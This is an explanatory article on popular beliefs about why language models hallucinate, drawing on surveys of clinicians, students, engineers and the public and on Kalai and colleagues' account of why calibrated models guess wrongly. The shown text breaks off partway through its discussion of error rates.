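# Folk theories of why language models make things up, and the remedies they favour or neglect

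## Hallucination, folk theories and how an AI assistant is built

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a language model, the kind of program that runs assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The statement may concern a date, a court ruling, the side effects of a drug or a nonexistent book. The model writes true and false statements in the same assured style, so readers can't tell them apart by how fluent they sound. People who use, buy or build these assistants have their own explanations for hallucination, and most of these explanations imply a remedy. For example, people who blame the training text will want better text, while those who blame the question will want users to learn how to ask better ones.

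*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives examples involving its first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of his doctoral thesis. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", dated 2002. DeepSeek gave a thesis on algebraic methods from Harvard in 2005, and Llama, Meta's model, gave one on learning and playing games from MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong.

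People in the same office will give different explanations for why this happened. Some will suppose that the training text had the birthday wrong or left it out. Others will blame the question, or point out that the chatbot had no database to look in. Those who follow the industry may just wait for the next version, while a sceptic will say that a machine for stringing words together cannot know anyone's birthday, or notice that it doesn't know.

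The example is already hard to explain with the simplest versions of these views. The question was very clear and allowed the model not to answer. The three different dates also don't look like one mistake copied from a faulty web page. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses "confabulation" only for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details, such as a random number inside the program, and not for errors that a model repeats consistently because its training text contained them. Newer versions have not eliminated the problem. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking newer models in November 2025 what the letters PGGB stand for. The answers were all wrong. GPT-5 suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 an investment fund on the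 New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

### What counts as a hallucination

Image researchers used "hallucination" around 2000 for the new pixels that a program fills in when it sharpens a picture. Andrej Karpathy, a machine-learning researcher, applied the word to text in a 2015 blog post about a network that made up web addresses, and it spread widely after the launch of ChatGPT. Specialists have never agreed on its meaning. Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024) reviewed 103 research papers on hallucination for *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*. They found 31 different frameworks for the concept, but a definition in only 44 of the papers. Some researchers prefer "confabulation" or "fabrication".

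Much of the disagreement is over what the statement has to be false about. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. In the first, a model names Haruki Murakami as winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which is a false claim about the world because Jon Fosse won. In the second, a model summarises a news article about a company's earnings and writes that revenue beat analysts' expectations when the article reported a miss, which contradicts the document it was given. A reader needs only the article to catch the second error, but needs outside knowledge to catch the first. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls a false claim about the world a factuality hallucination and a departure from a supplied text a faithfulness hallucination.

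An answer can be true of the world but unfaithful to its source document, or the reverse. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give the example of a document which states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where the games were held according to the document and replies "Paris", its answer is true of the world but contradicts the document. Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone who counts hallucinations should first state which source settles the truth, and which source takes precedence when two of them conflict. A claim that a product "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means little until its maker has stated both.

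Bang and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly than most. If a model whose training text stops in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, they would call the answer out of date rather than a hallucination, because it agrees with what the model learned. On the plainer definition, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) also adopts, a plausible false statement is a hallucination whatever its origin, and it misleads the person who relies on it just as much. Bang and colleagues still have a good reason for separating the two errors, which is that they need different remedies. Newer documents would correct the Tokyo answer, but they would do much less for a model that describes the unusual novels sold at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop the researchers made up, when it should decline to answer.

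### From training text to answer

An assistant takes shape in stages, and each popular explanation puts the fault at a particular one.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers run a very large body of writing through the model, which at every point assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to give the token that really came next a higher probability. After enough repetitions, the result is a base model. Its weights hold a compressed, lossy record of the text rather than a list of facts that anyone could look up, and nothing in the procedure labels a sentence true or false. OpenAI compares arbitrary facts to pet photographs labelled with each pet's birthday. An algorithm can learn from the photographs to tell cats from dogs, but it can't work out when a cat was born by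 looking at it. Spelling is learnable because, unlike birthdays, it follows patterns. People who blame bad or missing data place the fault in pretraining, as do people who believe a next-word predictor can never know anything, though in a different way.

In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, human judgements of which of two answers is better, and scored tasks. This changes the same weights that pretraining set. Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame for hallucination on how developers score models from this stage onwards, since the usual tests give a lucky guess more credit than "I don't know". People who expect the next model to solve the problem assume that developers' work on both training stages is unfinished and that more of it will fix hallucination.

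The weights then stay fixed while people use the product, but the input varies. The user types a prompt, and the product usually adds standing instructions and the earlier conversation. Explanations that blame the user for hallucination concern the prompt. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, also lists vague and conflicting prompts among the things that make hallucination more likely.

In retrieval, the product fetches documents or search results and places them in the model's input before the model answers. Engineers often call this retrieval-augmented generation. People who complain that a chatbot "has no database" are blaming missing or poor retrieval. Users do not always know whether retrieval has happened. In *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023), some participants thought that the chat window took its answers from the top web results in the separate search tool,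 which the researchers describe as a misunderstanding.

At the last stage, the model produces its answer one token at a time. It assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, a selection rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the input. Many products pick with some randomness, so asking for the same person's birthday three times can yield three different dates. The belief that models cannot tell when they are guessing concerns this stage, because the uncertainty in the probabilities is lost by the time the sentence is finished. Warnings to the reader and human checks come after this stage.

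Shao attributes hallucination to several causes rather than one, using the Swiss cheese model from accident research. Training data, the training process and the checking of outputs are slices with holes in them, and a falsehood gets through where the holes line up. Shao also concludes that hallucination is structurally inevitable as long as models work by next-token prediction. Kalai and colleagues disagree, pointing out that one could easily build a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise returns "I don't know". Such a program would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor assistant. Their reply therefore refutes the claim of inevitability without showing how much usefulness a more cautious model would have to give up.

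### Folk theories, and a way to examine them

A folk theory is an informal explanation of how a system works that guides what people do with it. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026), a psychologist at Yonsei University, uses "folk" to describe the kind of explanation, not the education of the person who gives it, so the term isn't meant to be condescending. An engineer who knows the technical account can still reason from a slogan when deciding what to buy. Several such slogans began as careful, limited arguments. The writer Ted Chiang's "blurry JPEG of the web", for instance, was an analogy with image compression. It becomes a folk theory when people use it to explain everything a model does.

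Such theories come from ordinary experience. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, ran focus groups with laypeople and found that they built explanations from terms like "machine learning", their own sessions with chatbots and comparisons with familiar objects. *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (2024), a study of people using a chatbot for data analysis, notes that a reworded prompt may well bring a better answer through randomness alone, which then seems to confirm the user's theory about wording. If someone had rephrased the birthday question between attempts, the new date would have looked like an effect of the rephrasing.

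It is plausible that beliefs of this kind decide which remedy people choose, but the evidence is thin. Li and colleagues report that folk theories shape the strategies users develop for dealing with chatbots. Their evidence is qualitative, and it concerns how people interact with a chatbot rather than how a hospital or a firm decides what to spend money on.

Lin's method treats a misconception as a true observation stretched too far. The analysis starts with the kernel of truth, identifies the distinction that the belief blurs, and traces the practical mistake that follows. A diagnostic question and a suggested fix complete it. Four distinctions do most of the work:

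- The training objective differs from the deployed product. A model that learned by predicting words may sit inside a system with search, a calculator and output checks.
- The learned distribution differs from a particular sample. One answer is a single draw from the many that a model could give.
- Memory comes in three forms: what the weights encode, what the current input contains, and what the product stores elsewhere and may or may not bring in.
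- Competence at a task differs from agency, meaning beliefs, desires and intentions of one's own.

Lin applies these to six beliefs.

| Belief | What is right in it | What it blurs | The mistake that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models are "just autocomplete" or "stochastic parrots" | Base models do learn by predicting the next token | Training objective and product | People dismiss abilities that come from the whole system |
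| Models give "the average of the internet" | Pretraining does fit the common patterns of a large corpus | Distribution and sample | Bland output seems a mathematical necessity when product settings often cause it |
| Models just memorise their training data | They do reproduce some passages word for word | The forms of memory | People take every output for copied text |
| Models remember everything about the user, or nothing | Weights stay fixed in use, while products may store chats | The forms of memory | People trust learning that never took place, or design as if nothing persists |
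| Post-training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do add separate filters | Weights and external filters | People expect to undo it at no cost |
| Models think like humans, or understand nothing | They perform many tasks well without human-like minds | Competence and agency | People credit models with beliefs, or wave away real abilities |

Lin's article is a conceptual argument without data, so it cannot show how common any of these beliefs is, and hallucination is not one of the six. But its method is easy to apply to hallucination, and one of Lin's own examples comes close. SAGE, an academic publisher, warns authors that some models learned only from text up to a certain year and may therefore give incorrect or incomplete information. The warning is partly true, as the Tokyo answer shows. But it confuses the model with the product, because an assistant that searches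 the web can find information newer than its training data. Lin would have the publisher ask whether the particular system relies only on its weights or also retrieves current information, and how the important claims were verified. A later training date also would not prevent a model from inventing a bookshop.

Applying the method to a belief about the cause of hallucination means asking what is right in the belief, which remedy it favours, how well that remedy works, and what the belief leaves out.

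### Measuring right answers, wrong answers and refusals to guess

Measuring how well a remedy works takes more than one number. A model abstains when it declines to answer, or says "I don't know", instead of guessing. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, so wrong answers and abstentions both count as zero. The error rate is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly; abstentions do not count as errors. Accuracy, the error rate and the share of abstentions add up to 100%.

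OpenAI reports results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75%, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got about a quarter right and gpt-5-thinking-mini a little under half.

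A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its results, so 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence should be correct. The standard comparison is with a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The forecaster doesn't need to know whether it will rain tomorrow, only how far to trust the forecast. A well-calibrated model can therefore still make many errors. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that answers every question wrongly, with 0% confidence each time. It is perfectly calibrated, but a user who ignores the confidence figures gets only false answers.

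## What clinicians, students, engineers and business advisers say

The evidence on why people think language models hallucinate comes from small studies, and the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. A questionnaire with a list of causes can't pick up a cause that isn't listed. An open question lets people write anything, but the researchers then have to sort the replies into their own categories. In a focus group, people hear other explanations before they give theirs.

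### Health professionals and medical researchers

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, surveyed 75 people online between 15 September and 18 December 2024. They call it a survey of clinicians, but only 23 respondents were physicians. Another 29 were medical researchers or scientists, 15 were data scientists or analysts, and most of the rest were biomedical engineers. Forty of the 75 used AI every day, and 30 expressed high trust in its answers.

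One question asked for the main causes of AI hallucinations and let respondents choose up to three from a list.

| Cause on the list | Times chosen | Where it puts the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient training data | 31 | Gaps in the training text |
| Biased training data | 31 | Training text that gives a skewed picture |
| Limitations in model architecture | 30 | The design of the model |
| Lack of real-world context | 26 | Unclear: a model with no experience of the world, or a prompt without the patient's details |
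| Overconfidence in AI-generated responses | 24 | Unclear: an overconfident model, or an overconfident user |
| Inadequate transparency of AI decision-making | 14 | The difficulty of tracing an answer, which is a reason for missing errors more than a source of them |
| Other | 4 | |

The last column is an interpretation, since the questionnaire lists the options without explaining them. The two options about data were chosen most often, but only narrowly. Respondents could choose both, so between 31 and 62 people blamed the data in at least one way. Together the two options received 39% of the 160 choices, but they would have received about a third if people had chosen at random among the six named causes.

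The list had no option for badly written prompts, or for training or tests that reward guessing. It also had none for next-word prediction, unless respondents took "model architecture" to cover it. Anyone who held one of these views had to write it in, and only four answers fell outside the list. The survey is therefore good evidence that people in medicine readily accept training data as a cause, but it can't show whether they would still put data first if the list had included badly written prompts or rewarded guessing.

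When asked in the same survey about the biggest limitations of current tools, respondents most often chose a lack of domain-specific knowledge (30), ahead of privacy and data security (25) and accuracy (24). This fits the emphasis on data, because someone who thinks a model knows too little medicine will naturally suppose that it was trained on too little medical text. But respondents were choosing from a fixed list, and a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why a model answers anyway.

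Kim and colleagues also asked what people did when they encountered a hallucination. Fifty-one people, 85% of those who answered, cross-checked with other sources. Twelve consulted a colleague or an expert, 11 ignored the output and moved on, and 11 stopped using the tool for similar tasks. One person changed the prompt and one told the model about its mistake. These answers may undercount medical users who reword their prompts, because respondents were asked what they did "to verify the information" and some may not have thought of rewording as verification. Rewording was also not on the list of options, so the one person who mentioned it had to write it in.

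Respondents most often mentioned encountering hallucinations in literature reviews (38 mentions), followed by data analysis (25), drafting research papers (16), patient diagnostics (15) and treatment recommendations (13). A researcher can look up a suspicious reference in a minute or two, but a plausible diagnosis is much harder to cross-check, so the 85% probably reflects desk research more than patient care.

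Later in the questionnaire, people could name in their own words the safeguards they thought most important. Manual checking came up 10 times and human supervision or expert review 8 times. Five suggestions were for confidence scores or similar indicators, 5 for better model architecture and training, 4 for teaching people about the limits of AI, and 3 for ethical guidelines and standards. Data and architecture drew 92 of the 160 choices in the question on causes, but only 5 of these 35 suggestions concerned how developers build or train models.

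This is some of the most direct evidence on how beliefs about cause relate to remedies, and it suggests a loose connection. A physician who blames the training data can't retrain the model, but can look up a dose. People may also have favoured checks over engineering because of the word "safeguards". Kim and colleagues report only totals for each question, so we can't tell whether people who blamed data asked for different safeguards from those who blamed overconfidence.

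### Computer engineering students

Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, used open questions instead. In autumn 2025 they asked 63 final-year computer engineering students at one university to describe hallucinations they had seen, explain how they recognised them, and discuss why language models hallucinate. One researcher labelled each passage in the replies by topic and the other checked the labels, agreeing with about 93% of those on causes. Fifty-two students answered the question about causes, though nine of them said they weren't sure. Five others said they didn't know.

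Most explanations blamed the way models generate text. Over 40% of the comments in this group referred to probability, usually the prediction of the next word from statistical patterns. Others pointed out that a model produces fluent sentences without checking them, or that it fills gaps with patterns it has learned. Twenty comments blamed the training data. Ten of these were about gaps, two about bias, and eight about errors, such as people repeating a false claim until the model picks it up. Fewer comments blamed vague or incomplete prompts, or said that a model can't think or doesn't understand what it writes. A few were wrong about the technology. One student suspected an ordinary bug in the code, and another thought that hallucination happens when "tokens get very large".

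Training data therefore ranks lower among the students than in the medical survey. This may be partly because final-year computer engineering students are more likely than physicians to have heard how a language model works. The format may also contribute, because the students could write about next-word prediction, which the medical survey did not offer as an option.

Shoufan and Esmaeil interpret the comments as signs that students have four mental models of what goes on inside an assistant.

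| Mental model | How the student pictures the assistant | Why it hallucinates | Remedy this would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | It looks up stored information | It finds nothing and makes something up | Fuller data, or a better database |
| Inductive pattern detection | It predicts likely words | Likely words need not be true | Checking answers against a source that holds facts |
| Ungrounded cognition | It produces text without understanding | It has no grasp of what is true | Keeping it away from work where truth matters |
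| Prompt constraint | It depends on the instructions it gets | The prompt leaves out something it needs | Better prompts |

The remedies in the table are mostly inferences, since the students were not asked for any. Shoufan and Esmaeil draw one of them, warning that a student who thinks of a model as a search engine may assume that complete training data would eliminate hallucination. They also suspect that this view explains why students so often blame the data, but the comments alone don't show that. One student blamed gaps in the data while describing a model that predicts rather than one that looks up answers, writing that models learn from huge amounts of text and guess where they lack data on a topic. A student could hold either view and still think that more data would help.

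The four models are also the researchers' own grouping. The study counts comments, and a student who wrote three sentences could contribute to three categories, so it doesn't show how many students held each model. One student may hold several models at once, believing, for example, that a chatbot predicts words, that it doesn't understand them, and that a clearer prompt would have helped.

Some students commented on the pressure to answer. One wrote that the model "doesn't know and it has to give an answer", and another had never seen GPT admit to not having one. Kalai and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the way developers score models. The students whom Shoufan and Esmaeil quote, however, treat constant answering as part of the machine's purpose or nature, which gives them no reason to ask developers to change it. None of them suggests that developers could reward a model for abstaining.

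In discussing the ungrounded-cognition model, Shoufan and Esmaeil themselves write that language models cannot recognise uncertainty at all, and they call the students who hold this view sophisticated. Researchers who measure calibration would treat this claim as a question to test. The claim is a good example of Lin's point that experts can hold folk theories too.

The students also used the word "hallucination" more broadly than researchers usually do. Nearly a quarter of the 87 comments describing problems were about wrong or nonexistent sources, and invented information was the next most common complaint. But 14% concerned answers that were incomplete, too general or irrelevant, and others described models that ignored an attached file, got stuck in loops or changed their answers when the user objected. A vague prompt is a very reasonable explanation for an irrelevant answer but a much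 weaker one for an invented journal article, so students who blame prompts may be explaining a different problem from the one that Kalai's birthday illustrates.

The errors people notice also influence their theories about the cause. Shoufan and Esmaeil think false citations dominate the reports because students can easily check whether a source exists, while flawed reasoning often passes unnoticed. If so, students build their theories from an unrepresentative set of errors. A citation to a nonexistent source looks like a failed search, so someone who mostly catches these errors could well conclude that the machine is a poor search engine.

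The students may also have understood the technology less well than their answers suggest. They answered online, under their own names, on their university's course platform, and could have looked up the answer or asked a chatbot. One introduced the standard account of patterns in training data with "upon doing some research". Shoufan and Esmaeil rightly argue that the answers still represent what the students chose to say, but an explanation copied for a questionnaire may have little to do with how the same student thinks when rushing to meet a deadline.

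In 96 usable comments, students described how they spot hallucinations. Slightly more than half described relying on judgement, for example by noticing that an answer seemed illogical or too long, or lacked evidence. The other 46% described some kind of verification. About 70% of these involved running the code or checking outside sources such as lecture slides and textbooks. In the remaining 30%, students went back to the same model and asked it for a source, asked how confident it was, or repeated the question to see whether the answer changed.

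Repeating the question shows a good practical grasp of how models produce answers, even if the student might describe the model as a database. A lookup should return the same entry every time, whereas a model that is guessing may give three different birthdays in three attempts, as DeepSeek did. Repetition would not expose a false answer learned from the training text, because the model would give the same answer each time.

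Shoufan and Esmaeil recommend teaching students that models predict words instead of retrieving facts, together with explicit routines for checking. They expect students who still think of models as search engines to keep underestimating the risk. They didn't test this, since they neither measured how well students detected hallucinations nor compared the habits of students with different mental models. They propose such experiments as future work.

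### Engineers and the idea of a young technology

Chenxu Liu and Cong Lin (2026; not the researchers with the same surnames cited earlier) interviewed 29 language-model engineers and users for a study in *Online Information Review*. The engineers saw hallucination as normal in the early stage of a technology's development. The users' tolerance for it varied with the context.

The engineers regard hallucination as a normal fault of an early technology and expect later versions to be reliable. This is more a forecast than an explanation, because it leaves open what has to change. An engineer who holds this view might expect the fix to come from larger models, cleaner data or better ways of scoring answers. For people outside the laboratory, the view suggests waiting, or putting up with errors for now.

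Engineers might be right about this, since they see improvements before anyone else does. They also have an interest in believing it, because it excuses the faults of a product they are working on. The study's 29 interviews, divided between engineers and users, can show that some people who build these systems hold this belief and what they mean by it, but not how common it is among engineers.

Liu and Lin sort the users' responses to hallucination into total resistance, compromise and concession, and proactive adaptation. They also propose using the user's intent and the criterion the answer had to meet to distinguish hallucinations from ordinary errors. Like the students, they count more than factual inaccuracy as hallucination, including output that departs from the user's intent or is inappropriate in context. Some of what the engineers called normal may therefore have been misunderstood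 requests rather than invented facts, and the two problems could improve at different rates.

The expectation of progress extends well beyond engineers. In the medical survey, 32 respondents were optimistic about the future of AI tools in their field, 24 were very optimistic, and 3 were pessimistic. A handful of the computer engineering students remarked that newer models hallucinate less. These responses did not answer a question about causes, and someone can be optimistic about AI in medicine while expecting hallucination to persist. But they suggest that others would be receptive to an engineer's view that hallucination is a passing stage.

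### What members of the public suppose

Many people seem to think that a chatbot looks things up. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post, reports a public survey in which 45% thought that an AI system responds to a prompt by looking up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the option that it guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it has learned. The post reports the survey at second hand, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the broad result, which agrees with other research. Lin cites user studies in which people confused generating text with searching for it, and even some final-year computer engineers thought of a chatbot as a search engine.

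The survey question was about how chatbots work in general, not about hallucination, so the link to hallucination is an inference, though a fairly natural one. Someone who believes that a chatbot looks up answers would blame a wrong answer on a wrong entry, a missing entry or a failed search, and all three call for better records or better access to them. They would have no reason to consider that the chatbot could have an accurate record and still write a false sentence about it.

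Many assistants now search the web before answering, so the belief that they look up answers is partly right for those products. When a survey that tests beliefs about the model marks the database answer as an error, respondents may have been thinking of the product.

Li and colleagues give a fuller description of lay beliefs, drawn from focus groups. People's theories covered three areas: where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it works, what characteristics it has, and what users expect of it. Only the first is about causes in the usual sense. A folk theory of chatbots therefore covers more than why they make errors, and someone may have firm expectations about when a chatbot is reliable without any explanation of why. Li and colleagues did not single out hallucination, so their study supports the claim that people have theories about a chatbot's sources of knowledge, but it does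 not show what people blame most for false answers.

People may also lack the words for such an account. *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study by CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, found that chatbot users in the United States and India had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information and generate language. They used human terms such as "thinking" and "reading" instead. Software engineers also say that a program is "thinking" when it is slow, so someone who says a chatbot has "read" something may have a detailed theory of machine reading or may just be using the closest familiar word.

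A study of apologies gives an idea of what people say when nobody asks them for a cause. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), participants read scenarios in which a chatbot made a mistake, and then described their reactions in their own words. One scenario contained a hallucination, one a factual error and one a biased answer. The researchers sorted the reactions into categories, and the differences between the scenarios are striking:

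| Reaction | Hallucination | Factual error | Biased answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust depends on how the chatbot performs in future | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| AI has limits and can make mistakes | 20% | – | – |
| Loss of trust | 18% | 9% | 15% |
| Plans to use AI differently | 15% | 9% | – |
| AI can learn or improve | 14% | 10% | – |
| The user's input or behaviour was at fault | 4% | 12% | 10% |
| The AI lacked the necessary or current information | – | 11% | – |
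| The training data was at fault | – | – | 9% |
| The programming was at fault | – | – | 12% |

A dash means that the researchers list no share for that reaction. They record nobody blaming the hallucination on the training data, the programming or a lack of information. Participants wrote instead about whether to trust the chatbot and how to use it in future. The medical respondents chose training data 62 times from a list, so some of that explanation's popularity may come from its being offered as an option. Without such a prompt, people seem to move quickly from noticing a hallucination to deciding what to do next.

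Only a small share of participants blamed the user, which is relevant to the belief about bad prompts. They did so nearly three times as often for the factual error as for the hallucination. But each type of error had only one scenario, so other differences between the stories could explain the gap. Participants also only imagined being the person wronged. People who have spent an hour rewriting prompts may be quicker to blame themselves or the machine.

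In the researchers' statistical test, participants were no angrier about the hallucination than about the other mistakes, but they were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after a hallucination than after a factual error. One possible explanation is that someone who sees an error as a gap in the chatbot's information can still expect it to be right about everything else, while after an invention it is harder to tell what else might be wrong. This would also explain why the participants who saw a hallucination wrote so much about conditional trust.

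For *Error Imaginations* (2025), Knor held two focus groups in September 2025 with 24 university students of design, law and sustainability management in Germany, and asked them about errors in AI answers to political questions. The students discussed their own experience and then looked at mock answers, some nonsensical and some refusals. They tended to describe errors either as natural limits of the technology or as mistakes by the user. Knor argues that both explanations repeat the way the industry talks about errors and draw attention away from the companies' responsibility.

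Her criticism is partly justified. An explanation that blames only the machine's nature and the user's carelessness leaves out the people who decided how to train the model, how to score it and whether it should answer at all. But students who call hallucination a technical limit may not have learned this from a company. Many critics of the industry say the same thing, and it is partly true. Knor's results come from a preliminary analysis of field notes from two discussions, so they can't establish where the students got their explanations.

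Her more unusual finding is that most of the students had never used generative AI for political information, and avoided it because of errors they imagined. They feared in particular that it could manipulate people without their noticing. Here a belief about AI errors does seem to lead to a remedy, which is not using the tool for that purpose. Knor points out that this avoidance also keeps the belief from being tested, because people who stay away never find out how often the answers are wrong or what the errors look like.

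### Published advice

Many organisations publish advice about hallucination, and their texts show which remedies they pair with which causes. The examples here are an illustrative sample of what advisers say, not evidence of whether they are right.

Editage's *What Are AI Hallucinations in Research*, a commercial guide for academic authors, attributes hallucination to the training objective, under which a model learns to produce likely text and a typical falsehood can score as well as a true sentence. The guide's example of a risky prompt asks for a literature review on the gut microbiome and depression with ten peer-reviewed citations. In the safer version, the author attaches eight papers, tells the model to use only those and to cite them by file name and page, and gives it a phrase to use when the papers do not support a claim.

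Editage's explanation concerns the training objective, which an author can't alter, so it recommends changing the prompt and supplying documents. The safer prompt narrows the question, puts reliable text into the input and permits the model to abstain. If it works, the author won't know which of these three remedies made the difference, and may well credit good prompting. Permission to abstain was not enough on its own to stop DeepSeek from inventing birthdays for Kalai.

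Medical advice tends to begin with the data. *The Clinicians' Guide to Large Language Models* lists many root causes of hallucinations, starting with the quality and volume of the training data. Next come the ways developers collect the data, train the model and fine-tune it, followed by word-by-word prediction, which the guide describes as another major cause. A busy reader who remembers only the start of the list will come away with the explanation that the medical respondents chose most often. This shows that the explanation has professional backing, though not that the respondents got it from the guide.

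*Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of the medical literature, cites a study that linked more than 64% of hallucinations to limits in reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The review treats this as a reason to look beyond larger sets of medical training data, but urges caution about the figure because it comes from one study and one set of test questions.

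Journal publishers and scientific societies also advise authors. The Association for Psychological Science warns that language models can write text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin objects that this warning treats a model as only a text generator and ignores products that combine it with search and verification. Lin wants editors to ask which prompts, settings and tools the author used, and how the author checked the result against primary sources.

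| Adviser | Intended reader | Cause named | Remedy recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editage | Academic authors | Training for likely text, whether or not it is true | Supply the papers, restrict the answer to them, allow "not covered" |
| *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* | Medical educators and health services | Weak reasoning as well as missing knowledge | Use models whose reasoning people can assess, test them on complex cases, validate the output |
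| Lin | Publishers and editors | The set-up of the particular system, including whether it retrieves current information | Ask how the author produced the text and checked it against primary sources |

All three advisers recommend checking or outside evidence, although they name different causes. The medical respondents, who blamed the data, also looked things up elsewhere. Checking is attractive because it requires no theory of the cause. It catches a false statement whether the fault lay in the training text, the prompt or the scoring. A person's habit of checking is therefore very weak evidence of what they believe the cause to be.

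Beliefs about why models hallucinate could matter more when the person holding them is a manager choosing a system for a whole organisation. Unlike a student, a large customer can ask for an assistant that searches a verified collection of documents and abstains more readily, and can compare suppliers' error rates. A manager who thinks hallucination comes from a missing database may spend the budget on document search, while one who blames employees may pay for courses in prompting. This effect on spending is conjecture, because none of these studies sampled managers or buyers, and Editage, the only commercial adviser in the table, writes for academic authors.

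## The belief that bad or missing data is to blame

People who blame bad data for hallucination may mean any of three things. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant states the wrong dose of a drug. The training text may have contained the wrong dose, perhaps on several websites that copied one another. It may have contained nothing about the drug, or too little for the model to learn the dose. Or the hospital's own list of doses may have been out of date, and the assistant repeated it accurately.

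Only developers can remove errors from the training text or fill its gaps, and only the hospital can correct its list. The list's faults are a separate problem because it usually reaches the model through retrieval rather than training. The medical respondents who blamed "insufficient" or "biased" training data were blaming the training text. If they are right, better text should mean fewer hallucinations, and perfect text should mean none.

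### Why perfect text still leads to errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to false statements even if the training text contains no errors. A model can avoid false statements by answering "I don't know" to everything or by reciting random passages from a flawless text. But such a model fails at the goal of pretraining, which is to match how probable each piece of language is in the training text. The proof therefore has to show that a model that does this well will make errors.

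It does so by comparing two tasks, writing statements and sorting them. The sorter is given plausible statements, for example about birthdays, and must mark each one valid or invalid. Half are true statements from the training text, and the rest are falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can serve as a sorter, because it gives every statement a probability. A statement counts as valid if its probability is above 1 divided by the number of plausible false statements.

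Kalai and colleagues then show that the two error rates are linked:

**error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid statements ÷ false statements) − calibration gap**

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways a sorter can fail. It may accept a falsehood because the model gives that falsehood a probability above the threshold. All the falsehoods together make up half the pile, so each one's share of the pile is only half the threshold. Every accepted falsehood therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the sorter's. The sorter may also reject a true statement because the model gives it too little probability. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements, taken together, about as much probability as the training text does. If the true ones among them get very little, the false ones must get the rest.

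The two subtracted terms are usually small. A person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so false statements far outnumber valid ones. The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability the model gives the accepted statements and the total the training text gives them. Pretraining tends to close this gap, Kalai and colleagues explain, because if the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions.

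A single birthday missing from the text illustrates the inequality. A calibrated model with no information about the birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter rejects every date. It is right about the false dates but wrong about the true one, and because the true date makes up half of the test, the sorter's error rate is 50%. The inequality then puts the model's error rate at 99.5% or more, counting "I don't know" as a second valid reply. The actual error rate from guessing at random is 99.7%.

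The proof doesn't depend on the model producing text one word at a time. The students who blamed next-word prediction were close to the cause, but the tendency to err comes from fitting the probabilities of language, so a model that fitted them another way would have it too.

### Working out an error rate for birthdays

The inequality does not show how often sorting fails. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the singleton rate, the share of facts in the training text that appear exactly once. The idea comes from Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 belong to species that appear only once in the notebook. Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. The next bird is in much the same position as a record removed at random from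 the notebook. The removed bird's species will be missing from the other 99 records only if it was a singleton, which is true of 20 records in 100.

The same reasoning works for birthdays. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text appear only once, then about 20% of new birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the text never gave. The model can only guess at these, and it will nearly always be wrong.

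So if a perfect corpus contains 1,000 birthday statements and 200 of them are singletons, a base model should get about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The 1,000 birthdays are statements, not people. If the corpus covered 1,000 people, 200 of them once and 800 of them five times each, it would contain 4,200 statements and the singleton rate would be below 5%.
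- Birthdays follow no pattern, and there is only one way to write each date.
- Users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, so celebrities come up more often than strangers.
- The model is calibrated in the limited sense above.

Even then, 20% is an estimate rather than a guaranteed minimum. The full theorem, which holds with 99% probability, subtracts three terms:

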